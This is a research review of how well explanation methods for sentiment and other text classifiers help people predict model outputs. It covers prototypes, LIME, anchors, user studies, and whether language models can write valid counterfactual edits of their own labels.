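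*Robust Text Classification* (2023) tests prototype networks on altered texts, including IMDB reviews. Accuracy on these texts shows whether the model still predicts the right label, but the closest prototype can change, for example from one about acting to one about music, even when the label doesn't. To test the explanation, someone would have to paraphrase reviews and record how often the closest prototype stays the same. There seem to be no published results of this kind for sentiment classifiers.

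### Ways to make the similarity visible

The easiest remedy is to also show the closest prototype of the other label, with its similarity. For the example review, this would distinguish "A dull comedy" from "A good but slow film". *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites 2004 research by Doyle and colleagues, who found that examples near the boundary between classes are often more informative than the closest ones. The 2025 paper also recommends examples that are typical of their class, which borderline examples usually aren't, so a display may need both.

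Matching parts of texts instead of whole texts leaves fewer possible reasons for a match. A reader can compare two phrases more easily than two paragraphs, and notices sooner when a match makes no sense, as with the film that someone watched for two hours. But shorter texts don't show the reader how the model measures similarity.

Controlled edits can reveal some of what the model treats as similar. *This looks like what?* suggests changing one property of an image, such as its colour, to see whether the prototype still matches. With reviews, one could remove the exclamation marks or change the subject. Under the scoring rule, the example review's similarity stays at 1 when "film" is changed to "comedy" or "good" to "clever", but drops to 0.018 when "good" is changed to "fine". After a few such edits, a reader would suspect that only certain words count. The survey also considers asking another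 model to describe what a prototype and an input have in common, but warns that the description may not match what the classifier does.

A more ambitious remedy is to build the way people judge similarity into the model. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) uses a psychological theory in which people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against those only one has. If the features were scored words, the example review and "A clever, warm comedy" would share none and would no longer match perfectly. The paper illustrates its prototypes with handwritten digits, where a reader can recognise features such as lines and loops. The features of a review would be harder to display.

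Researchers could also train the similarity measure on people's answers to questions like Ming and Qu's. The wording of the questions would matter a great deal, because people asked which text is most similar overall would probably match "A good film, moving but slow" with "A good film, moving but dull", even though "dull" is a much harsher criticism than "slow". A classifier trained on such answers might become easier to follow but less accurate.

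Users can also replace prototypes they find unhelpful. After their first study, Ming and Qu revised 13 prototypes and deleted 5. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, and agreement between the model's matches and the most popular answers rose from 61.8% to 68.2%. They call this increase significant, but it amounts to about four questions out of 61.

Proto-Trex lets users suggest a replacement for a prototype and state how certain they are, from 0 to 1. In one test, the user suggested replacing a long complaint with "They offer a bad service". At a certainty of 0.5 the suggestion had no effect, because any two clearly negative prototypes were already more similar than that. At a certainty of 1, the short sentence replaced the complaint, and accuracy was 93.79%, compared with 93.64% without any interaction. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that users can have clearer explanations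 without losing accuracy. The result may also mean that many different complaints would have worked equally well, in which case a reader learns little more from the displayed sentence than that the review is negative.

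## Whether readers predict the classifier better

An explanation can be true without helping anyone predict what the classifier will do next. Two experiments have tested whether explanations help people make these predictions, and the results seem to conflict. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who had seen anchors were nearly always right when they predicted a model's output. In 2020, Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit from anchors, counterfactuals or prototypes on film reviews.

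### An experiment in which people could decline to answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, but none of the tasks involved sentiment. In two tasks that used tables of personal data, the students predicted whether a classifier would put someone's income above $50,000 and whether a classifier would expect a released prisoner to be arrested again. They also predicted how a question-answering system would respond to questions about two pictures.

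For each table of data, the students looked through ten of the classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its output for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. Each student used LIME for one table and anchors for the other. They had to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The results table below covers the rounds before any explanation and after the first one.

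| Task | Explanation | Cases answered (%) | Answers that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | none | 79.6 | 54.8 |
| income | LIME | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| income | anchor | 43.1 | 100.0 |
| re-arrest | none | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| re-arrest | LIME | 55.4 | 98.1 |
| re-arrest | anchor | 24.6 | 97.8 |
| picture 1 | none | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| picture 1 | LIME | 71.5 | 57.5 |
| picture 1 | anchor | 31.9 | 93.0 |
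| picture 2 | none | 30.8 | 68.4 |
| picture 2 | LIME | 54.2 | 76.3 |
| picture 2 | anchor | 27.3 | 98.9 |

With anchors, 93–100% of the answers were right, compared with 57.5–98.1% with LIME. Anchors prevented confident mistakes, as they were designed to. On the income task, students answered wrongly in about 36% of all cases without an explanation, about 28% with LIME and none with an anchor. They were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with 28.5 with LIME.

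But the students who used anchors answered far fewer questions. On the re-arrest task, students were equally accurate with either method, but those who used LIME answered more than twice as many questions. The samples were also small: if half of the students used each method, the perfect score on income comes from only about 56 answers.

### An experiment with four controls

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The texts were sentences from film reviews, and the tabular data were income records from the collection used in the 2018 experiment. Each test covered LIME, anchors, prototypes, counterfactuals from the Decision Boundary method, or a Composite of all four.

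In the forward simulation test, participants went through four rounds:

1. They studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's labels.
2. They predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new examples, without looking back.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the labels from round 2 again.

In the counterfactual simulation test, a program altered sentences by swapping words at random for similar ones. Participants predicted the classifier's label for each altered sentence twice, first without an explanation of the original sentence's label and then with one.

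The design had four controls:

- **Separate test items.** Participants never saw an explanation of the label they had to predict. LIME displays the classifier's predicted probability, so it would simply have given away the answer.
- **An unexplained baseline.** Participants made every prediction once without explanations, and the result was the change from that score.
- **Balance by correctness.** In the forward test, the classifier was wrong on half of the items. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered versions kept the original label.
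- **Forced answers.** Participants had to predict a label for every item.

The scoring rule shows why the balance matters. It labels "A good film, moving but slow" and "A dull comedy" correctly, but gets "Not a good film" and "An unforgettable masterpiece" wrong. A reader who only judges the writer's opinion will predict two of the rule's four labels, while one who also applies the anchor {good} will predict three, because the anchor gives the rule's label for "Not a good film". If the test contained only texts that the rule labels correctly, both readers would predict every label and the anchor would seem useless.

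A person who judged sentiment perfectly would have predicted about 81% of the classifier's labels on a random sample of film-review sentences, but 50% on the balanced sample. The balanced sample contains far more of the classifier's mistakes than a reader would normally see, so its scores don't show how well people would predict labels in ordinary use.

Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement must come from the explanations alone is too strong, because by the last round participants had also studied the examples twice and seen the test items before. A control group that repeated the rounds without explanations would have shown how much of the change was due to practice.

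### Small changes and wide intervals

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.67% of the labels on film-review sentences and 70.74% on income records. The table shows the change in these scores afterwards, in percentage points, with both kinds of test combined.

| Explanation | Change on reviews | 95% interval | Change on income records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | −8.6 to +10.6 | +11.25 |
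| Anchor | +1.71 | −7.7 to +11.1 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | −6.0 to +13.4 | +1.68 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | −15.2 to +11.3 | +5.27 |
| Composite | +3.80 | −7.3 to +14.9 | +0.33 |

None of the changes on reviews was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show that the explanations are useless. Every interval includes a loss of at least 6 points and a gain of more than 10, which would be worthwhile. The experiment would have needed about seven times as many responses to distinguish a gain of 3.68 points from zero. Among the changes on income records, only LIME's was significant (p = 0.014).

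Hase and Bansal also combined reviews and income records to compare the two kinds of test. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.53 points on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032, with an interval from about 1 to 18 points), but accuracy fell by 2.64 points on forward tests. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when readers can see them next to the item in question. Some participants said the examples were hard to remember during the forward test.

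The prototype result is weak evidence about sentiment classifiers. Hase and Bansal say that prototypes did well on both kinds of data, but their tables give no separate figure for counterfactual tests on reviews. They also made twenty comparisons, and about one of those would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance even if no explanation had any effect. A prototype model replaces the ordinary network, so participants who saw prototypes were presumably predicting a different classifier than the other participants were.

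### Two reviews from the counterfactual test

One test item changed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The classifier labelled both versions positive. Participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations got three of six answers right beforehand and five of six afterwards.

LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, and "sucks" a weight of only −0.23. Both positive words were still in the altered version, and "bothers" is no harsher than "sucks", so a reader could infer that the label would probably stay positive. The prototype explanation highlighted "but" and "funny", which also remained. However, two extra right answers could easily be luck, since six people guessing by coin toss would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

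None of the explanation methods improved readers' accuracy on another item, which changed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The classifier's label went from positive to negative. After seeing the explanations, readers got 7 of 13 answers right.

The anchor for the original sentence was {bittersweet}. It didn't apply to the altered sentence, so a reader who understood anchors should have said "I don't know", which wasn't an option in this test. Some readers may have thought that losing the anchor would reverse the label. They would have been right here only by luck, because losing an anchor doesn't have to change the label.

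LIME pointed towards the wrong answer because its weights describe the effect of removing a word, not of adding a new one such as "devoid". It listed five words with weights smaller than 0.04 and a starting value of 0.91, so together the words could move the score by less than 0.2. Three of the five were the words that had changed, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that changing them made little difference.

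The other two explanations were hard to apply. The Decision Boundary method showed that the classifier labelled a version with "sappy", "link" and "unique" negative, but readers couldn't tell whether "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" would have the same effect. The closest prototype was a sentence praising a first-time director, with no words highlighted.

Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. The anchor gave a sufficient word, but readers needed to know which words were necessary to the classifier's original prediction to judge whether the altered sentence would change it.

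### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

The experiments differ most importantly in how they treated uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues excluded "I don't know" answers when they calculated accuracy, so an explanation could score well by making people more cautious. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, so being cautious could not raise anyone's accuracy.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the students in the 2018 experiment had tossed a coin whenever they chose "I don't know". Their overall accuracy would have been about:

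| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 54% | 66% | 72% |
| re-arrest | 71% | 77% | 62% |

Anchors would still have been the best choice for income, but for re-arrest they would have been worse than no explanation. People can often guess better than chance, so the real figures might have been higher. Even so, the advantage of anchors over LIME depends partly on letting people decline to make a prediction.

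Both ways of scoring are valid. If a reader can run the classifier whenever they are unsure, declining to predict does little harm and a confident mistake may do a lot, so the 2018 measure is better. A reader who has to predict the label of every review needs the 2020 measure. An experiment could provide both measures by asking people to predict every label and rate their confidence in each prediction.

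The kind of data also matters. A rule about marital status applies to many income records, because each record has only about a dozen entries, many with few possible values, but a rule about the word "bittersweet" applies to very few reviews. If each anchor word occurred in one sentence out of a hundred, the 16 anchors in a forward test would apply to at most 16% of the new sentences, and readers would have to guess the rest without help. This may be why the gain from anchors was larger on counterfactual tests, where most of the original words remain, than on forward tests (5.66 points compared with 0.86), though neither gain was significant.

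The task may also affect whether explanations help. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) asked crowd workers to predict the outputs of classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and to edit the reviews to lower the classifier's confidence. None of the explanations helped them predict the labels. But seeing the word weights of a simple linear classifier helped them lower its confidence, and a global explanation helped them lower BERT's. The workers made about 7.5 edits per review and saw the classifier's response to each one, so they could test their ideas in a way that participants in the other experiments could not.

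No published study seems to have repeated Hase and Bansal's comparison of anchors, counterfactuals and prototypes on a sentiment classifier newer than their recurrent network.

### Ratings and usefulness

Asking people whether an explanation is good is much easier than testing whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal did both. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On reviews, LIME had the highest average rating at 4.78, followed by the Composite at 4.47 and prototypes at 4.45. Anchors averaged 3.86 and the Decision Boundary method averaged 3.85.

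These ratings didn't predict whether the same person would get the item right. On reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest relationship is possible, but ratings can't replace a test. In the 2018 experiment, preferences matched the results better. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more accurate with them, and even the two who expected to do better with LIME did better with anchors.

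*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reports the clearest mismatch. The study used the same four rounds as the forward test above, but with classifiers that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Each of the 36 participants saw explanations from LIME, anchors or SHAP, which, like LIME, gives every word a weight. The ratings are average scores from 1 to 5 for whether participants understood why the detector had reached its decision.

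| Explanation | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1 | 64.4 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 77.8 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4 | 69.9 | 2.57 |

People liked LIME best, but it significantly lowered their accuracy (p = 0.006). No other method changed accuracy significantly. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest accuracy may have fallen partly because LIME showed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word.

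The comparison put anchors at a disadvantage. The standard search often failed to finish a document within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the precision threshold from the usual 0.95 to 0.75, which meant readers saw rules that could fail a quarter of the time. The results also may not apply to sentiment classifiers, because most people can tell when a weight for "dull" looks wrong but have little idea which words a detector of machine-written text should use.

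Trust, like ratings, is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps readers. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six ways of displaying explanations, including LIME and anchors, on a biased model that recommended loans. The better people understood a display, the less they trusted the model. Lower trust in a flawed classifier may therefore be a sign that the explanation worked.

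### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers, written in ordinary sentences, help people predict its other answers. They used yes/no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

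The volunteers had to answer every time, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 answers in each round, the margin of error on either figure is at least 3.6 points, so the gain could be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people anticipate the model, but the human results are only weak evidence for this. Explanations seem mainly to make people surer of their predictions.

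Judging by their comments, the volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. They did badly when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, just as the anchor {bittersweet} didn't help once the word was gone. Some explanations also led people away from a right answer. One had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer wrongly expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous.

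Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, which could decline to answer. Explanations raised the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 31 points and that of the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15. But a refusal counted as a wrong answer, so a model could improve its score just by answering more often. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1 answered 76.8% of the questions without explanations and 91.9% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but about 13 of those 15 points came from answering more questions, because its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

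This scoring has the opposite effect from the 2018 experiment's, which didn't penalize readers for declining to predict, so cautious readers did well. The large gains for models and the small gain for people therefore don't show that models use explanations better. The models were also poor substitutes for the volunteers, since their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, and chance alone would give about 50% if yes and no were equally common.

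### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models as the readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, has a predictor guess a model's answer to a changed question with and without an explanation, much as in the counterfactual test from 2020. This makes large experiments possible, but a language model that can already do the task may not need the explanation.

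Poché and colleagues tested how well four language models could predict a classifier's output. On film reviews, the models almost always just gave the true label. Across several kinds of text, explanations such as LIME weights, written justifications and lists of concepts slightly improved the predictions of three models but worsened those of the fourth, Llama 3.1. Explicitly telling a model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

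Researchers can hide the names of the labels, calling them "Class 0" and "Class 1", to stop models from judging the text themselves. But when Poché and colleagues did this, an "explanation" that merely named the class behind each code beat every real concept-based explanation, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. An anchor such as {good} for Class 0 could also reveal which class is which. They recommend including this empty explanation in every such test, to show how much of a score comes from revealing the labels, and using more items on which the classifier is wrong.

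Stronger readers may even do worse with an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had five language models, from the small Gemma 3 to Claude Opus 4.8, read two Qwen models' explanations of their own answers and predict how those models would answer. The original explanations didn't help any of the readers. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones predict worse. The new explanations made specific claims about what would change an answer, and many were wrong.

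## Whether a language model can state what would change its own label

A language model that labels reviews can also edit them, so a user can simply ask it what would have changed its label. The edited review is a self-generated counterfactual, meaning one written by the same model whose label it is meant to explain. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed a test for such edits, which they call a self-consistency check:

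1. The user gives the model a review and asks for its sentiment.
2. The user asks the model to edit the review, changing as little as possible, so that it would receive the opposite label.
3. The user opens a new conversation, gives the model only the edited review, and asks for its sentiment.

The counterfactual is valid if the label in step 3 is the one the user requested.

Step 3 needs a new conversation because the old one contains a request for, say, a negative review, and the model might answer "negative" because of that request rather than the text. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters label edits both in the old conversation and in a new one. They found that the old conversation could raise or lower the share of valid edits. When one Mistral model was asked to rewrite school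 maths problems so that its answer would become a given number, it gave that number 86% of the time in the old conversation but never in a new one. On SST2 film-review sentences, a DeepSeek reasoning model's edits were valid 54% of the time in the old conversation and 92% in a new one.

MiCE and TCE-SEARCH run the classifier on many candidate edits and return one that worked. In step 2 of this procedure, by contrast, the language model writes a single edit without testing it, so it has to predict its own label. It might do this better than an outside editor. Madsen and colleagues point out that the same learned numbers produce both the label and the edit, so the editing could in principle draw on whatever determines the label. They add that if a model imitates people well both when it labels and when it edits, its edits will pass the check even if it has no special access to its own workings.

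The advantages of self-generated counterfactuals are mainly practical. They need no gradients, probabilities or second model, so they work with a model that users can reach only through a paid service. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) estimates that LIME and similar methods take 100 to 1,000 calls to a language model for each label. A self-generated counterfactual needs only three. The edit also implies a prediction about the model's behaviour that anyone can check, which a written justification does not.

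### Flip rates on film reviews

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues ran the check on IMDB reviews with Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models. Llama 2 and Mistral usually passed, but Falcon did poorly. The results changed little whether the prompt asked how "you" or "a human" would label the review.

They had to leave out every review that the model had labelled wrongly, although wrong labels are the ones most worth explaining. The request names a target label, and a wrong label might already match it, so an unchanged text would pass.

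The check also puts no limit on the size of an edit. In one published example, a reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Llama 2, asked to make as few edits as possible, wrote a longer review that calls the film thrilling and excuses both faults. The counterfactual counted as faithful because the label changed, but it does not show which words had made the original review negative.

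Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, therefore also measured the size of the edits. They tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models on film reviews and on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They asked for the edit in three ways. The plain prompt gives the text and its label and asks for a minimal edit. The same-conversation prompt asks for the edit in the conversation where the model gave the label. The rationale prompt asks the model to first list the words that caused the label and then change only those. The table shows the flip rates on film reviews, in per cent.

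| Model | Plain | Same conversation | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3, 3B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| LLaMA-3, 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-3, 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 |
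| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 |

Across both tasks, the rank correlation between a model's size and its flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an average gain of about 12 percentage points. The gains were uneven, though. With the plain prompt, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised LLaMA-3's flip rate on film reviews by 36 points, while going from 8 to 70 billion, more than three doublings, added only 2.5. Most of the trend comes from very small models failing. Some of those failures may not be due to poor edits, because a model that gives almost every review the same label can't pass the check however well it edits.

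In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results on SST2, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often than the smaller one in all three families: 94% compared with 42% for Llama, 98% compared with 84% for Mistral, and 99% compared with 98% for Gemma. Yet they write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often.

A high flip rate may not show self-knowledge. In their plain prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues ask for an edit that would change the prediction of "the classifier", without mentioning that the classifier is the model itself. In their example, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any competent classifier would change its label after this edit, so a model can write it without any information about its own peculiarities.

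### Naming the important words before or after the edit

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured closeness, which is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, and the share of changes that fall in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. These are the averages over the ten models on film reviews:

| Prompt | Flip rate (%) | Closeness | Share of changes in marked evidence |
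|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 57.9 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| same conversation | 62.3 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| rationale first | 59.3 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Asking for a rationale made the edits smaller and moved them towards the evidence people had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, but their film-review figures only partly support this. The rationale prompt had a lower flip rate than the same-conversation prompt for seven of the ten models, but a higher one than the plain prompt for six of them, including all four LLaMA models.

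Flip rates fell most clearly in the three largest Qwen models, by 7 to 11 points compared with the plain prompt. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 199 reviews, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but a drop of 11 probably isn't.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found a more consistent pattern on SST2. Asking for a rationale lowered validity in six of their seven models and made the valid edits smaller in six of seven. For the larger Gemma model, validity fell from 99% to 86%, and the average edit shrank from 72% of the text to 30%.

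One possible reason is that the listed words are not all the words that matter. Suppose a language model labelled reviews exactly as the scoring rule does, and named only "moving" as the reason for its positive label on "A good film, moving but slow". Changing that word to "tedious" would be a small edit that looks sensible to a person, but the total would be 1, so the label would stay positive. Agreement with human-marked evidence can therefore improve while validity gets worse.

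Tan and colleagues reversed the order by having a model write a counterfactual and then use it to pick the most important words in the original review. To score the chosen words, they masked them, asked the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment would flip, and had it label the result. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label changed. They tested LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o on 100 reviews from each of three collections.

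The counterfactuals helped slightly and unevenly. For GPT-4o choosing one word from each SST2 sentence, the rate was 62% when it chose directly and 69% when it compared the sentence with a counterfactual. On short Amazon reviews, both rates were 69%. With LLaMA3-70B and five words from each IMDB review, the rate rose from 72% to as much as 80%. With only 100 reviews in each comparison, a gain of seven or eight points could be partly luck.

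The measure can also count irrelevant words as important. Replacing "film" with "dull" reverses the scoring rule's label on the example review, so "film" would count. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show how often this happens, but Tan and colleagues compared only different ways of asking the model.

### Tasks where the smallest change is known

None of these experiments could show whether a much smaller edit would also have worked. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by using tabular data instead of free text. Each record has two to four entries, which a template turns into sentences. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease.

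The income task has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 possible records. Mayne and colleagues had each model label all of them, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary. They could then check whether a counterfactual was valid and find the closest record to the original that had the other label. The accuracy of the predictions didn't matter, because the counterfactuals had to explain the model's own labels.

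They measured distance as the average change per entry, with each change divided by that entry's full range. For records *x* and *x*′ with *p* entries, this is:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*p*) Σ |*x*_k − *x*′_k| / range_k

The excess distance of a valid counterfactual *x*′ is *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*), where *x*\* is the closest record to the original record *x* with the other label. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. If *x*\* differs from *x* only in being 10 years older, the smallest distance is ½ × 10/79 = 0.06. A counterfactual that made the person 40 years older would have a distance of 0.25 and an excess of 0.19.

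Each model wrote counterfactuals under two prompts. The unconstrained prompt only asked for a record that would receive the other label. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest change that would do this, explained how to calculate the distance, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. The results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, were:

| Task | Prompt | Valid (%) | Average excess distance | Exactly the smallest change (%) |
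|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | unconstrained | 100 | 0.16 | 4.3 |
| income | minimal | 49.6 | 0.02 | 26.2 |
| house prices | unconstrained | 100 | 0.42 | 0 |
| house prices | minimal | 40.3 | 0.01 | 23.9 |
| heart disease | unconstrained | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| heart disease | minimal | 31.7 | 0.02 | 17.5 |

With the unconstrained prompt, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but they went far past the boundary. An excess of 0.16 on the income task equals about 25 unnecessary years of age. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time. Knowing that the model values such a house above $1.5 million tells a reader almost nothing about where its boundary lies.

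With the minimal prompt, the models usually proposed changes too small to change their own label. Average validity over the seven models on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The small excess distances in the table are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change crosses the boundary only if the original record was already close to it. No model found the smallest change for more than 32% of the records on any task.

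Edits that fail to change the label are more harmful than edits that are larger than necessary, because they leave the user with a false belief about the model. For example, a user might be told that a slightly larger house would have changed the prediction when it would not have. A user who is shown a mansion instead just learns little about the model.

### Why the models miss the boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes. One was that a model's labels might change with the wording of the question, leaving no fixed boundary for a counterfactual to cross. They wrote 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them. The labels were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

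The models might also have failed because they couldn't calculate the distances. To check this, the researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which was closest. The models without a separate reasoning stage were right 58–72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures. But o3 was right every time, and most of its minimal counterfactuals were still invalid.

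The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own labels. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while producing counterfactuals for house prices. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly, but it reasoned about what generally makes houses expensive and never predicted its own label for the new record. This evidence is only suggestive, because such texts may not reflect the model's real computation.

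Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan in which it had to propose a change, predict its own label, adjust the change and repeat this for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. Many of the self-predictions seemed to be wrong. They suggest that training may be the cause, because it rewards models for knowledge about the world but not for predicting their own output in another conversation.

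The trade-off between validity and minimality also persisted when the researchers reworded the requests, used other measures of distance and made the models' outputs more random.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Kalyvas and colleagues report that larger models write valid counterfactuals that stay close to the original text, while Mayne and colleagues report that no model writes counterfactuals that are both valid and minimal. These findings are compatible because an edit can stay close to the original and still change more than is needed to flip the label.

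Suppose a model reverses its label on a 200-word review by changing 40 words, for a closeness of 0.8. The smallest edit that reverses the label might change 38 words, in which case the model's edit is nearly as small as possible, or just one word, in which case 39 of the 40 changes were unnecessary. The closeness is 0.8 either way. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether an edit is the smallest possible.

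Kalyvas and colleagues don't report undoing the changes in each valid edit one at a time, which would have revealed at least some of the unnecessary changes.

The results on model size are also compatible. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and the flip rates on film reviews rose most steeply below 8 billion.

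Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, yet their largest models kept flip rates above 80%, perhaps because the inputs were reviews rather than tables. A table has an obvious smallest step, such as one year of age, and a change that small will usually not flip the label. In a review, the natural step is to replace a word of praise with a word of criticism, which can move the score a long way. Most people also agree on which words are praise, but they don't know how large a house must be for a given model to value it at $1.5 million. If this explanation is right, the models did better on reviews because the task was easier, and the same trade-off could reappear in mixed reviews where the label depends on fine distinctions.

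### Later models and other tasks

The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since had successors. The results suggest that the models do convey some information about themselves. However, the study used ordinary written explanations rather than counterfactuals, and again mainly tabular data.

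Five other language models were given a question and the tested model's answer, with and without its explanation, and then predicted its answer to a similar question. Including the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. The model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that a model's explanation can contain information about its behaviour that an outsider wouldn't guess.

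But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Generating a counterfactual is more demanding than this test, because the model has to state exactly which change would alter its answer.

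Models do much worse at this when they can't simply swap in opposite words. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models, most of them fairly small, to change a medical exam question so that a different answer would become correct. One valid change doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. A failed attempt changed only the patient's sex and left the model's answer the same. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. The best model answered 87.1% of the questions correctly but produced valid changes for only 63.3%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the flip rates on reviews, because a change also had to be plausible and limited, and language models judged the changes without any check by doctors.

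Training might help. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies this approach for counterfactuals and for lists of important words, and relies mainly on the self-consistency check to judge the results. However, a model trained only to pass that check could learn to rewrite every review from scratch, as Llama 2 did with the one about Ned Kelly. So the training would also have to penalise unnecessary changes, but researchers can count these exactly only in small, fully labelled tasks like those of Mayne and Kearns's team.
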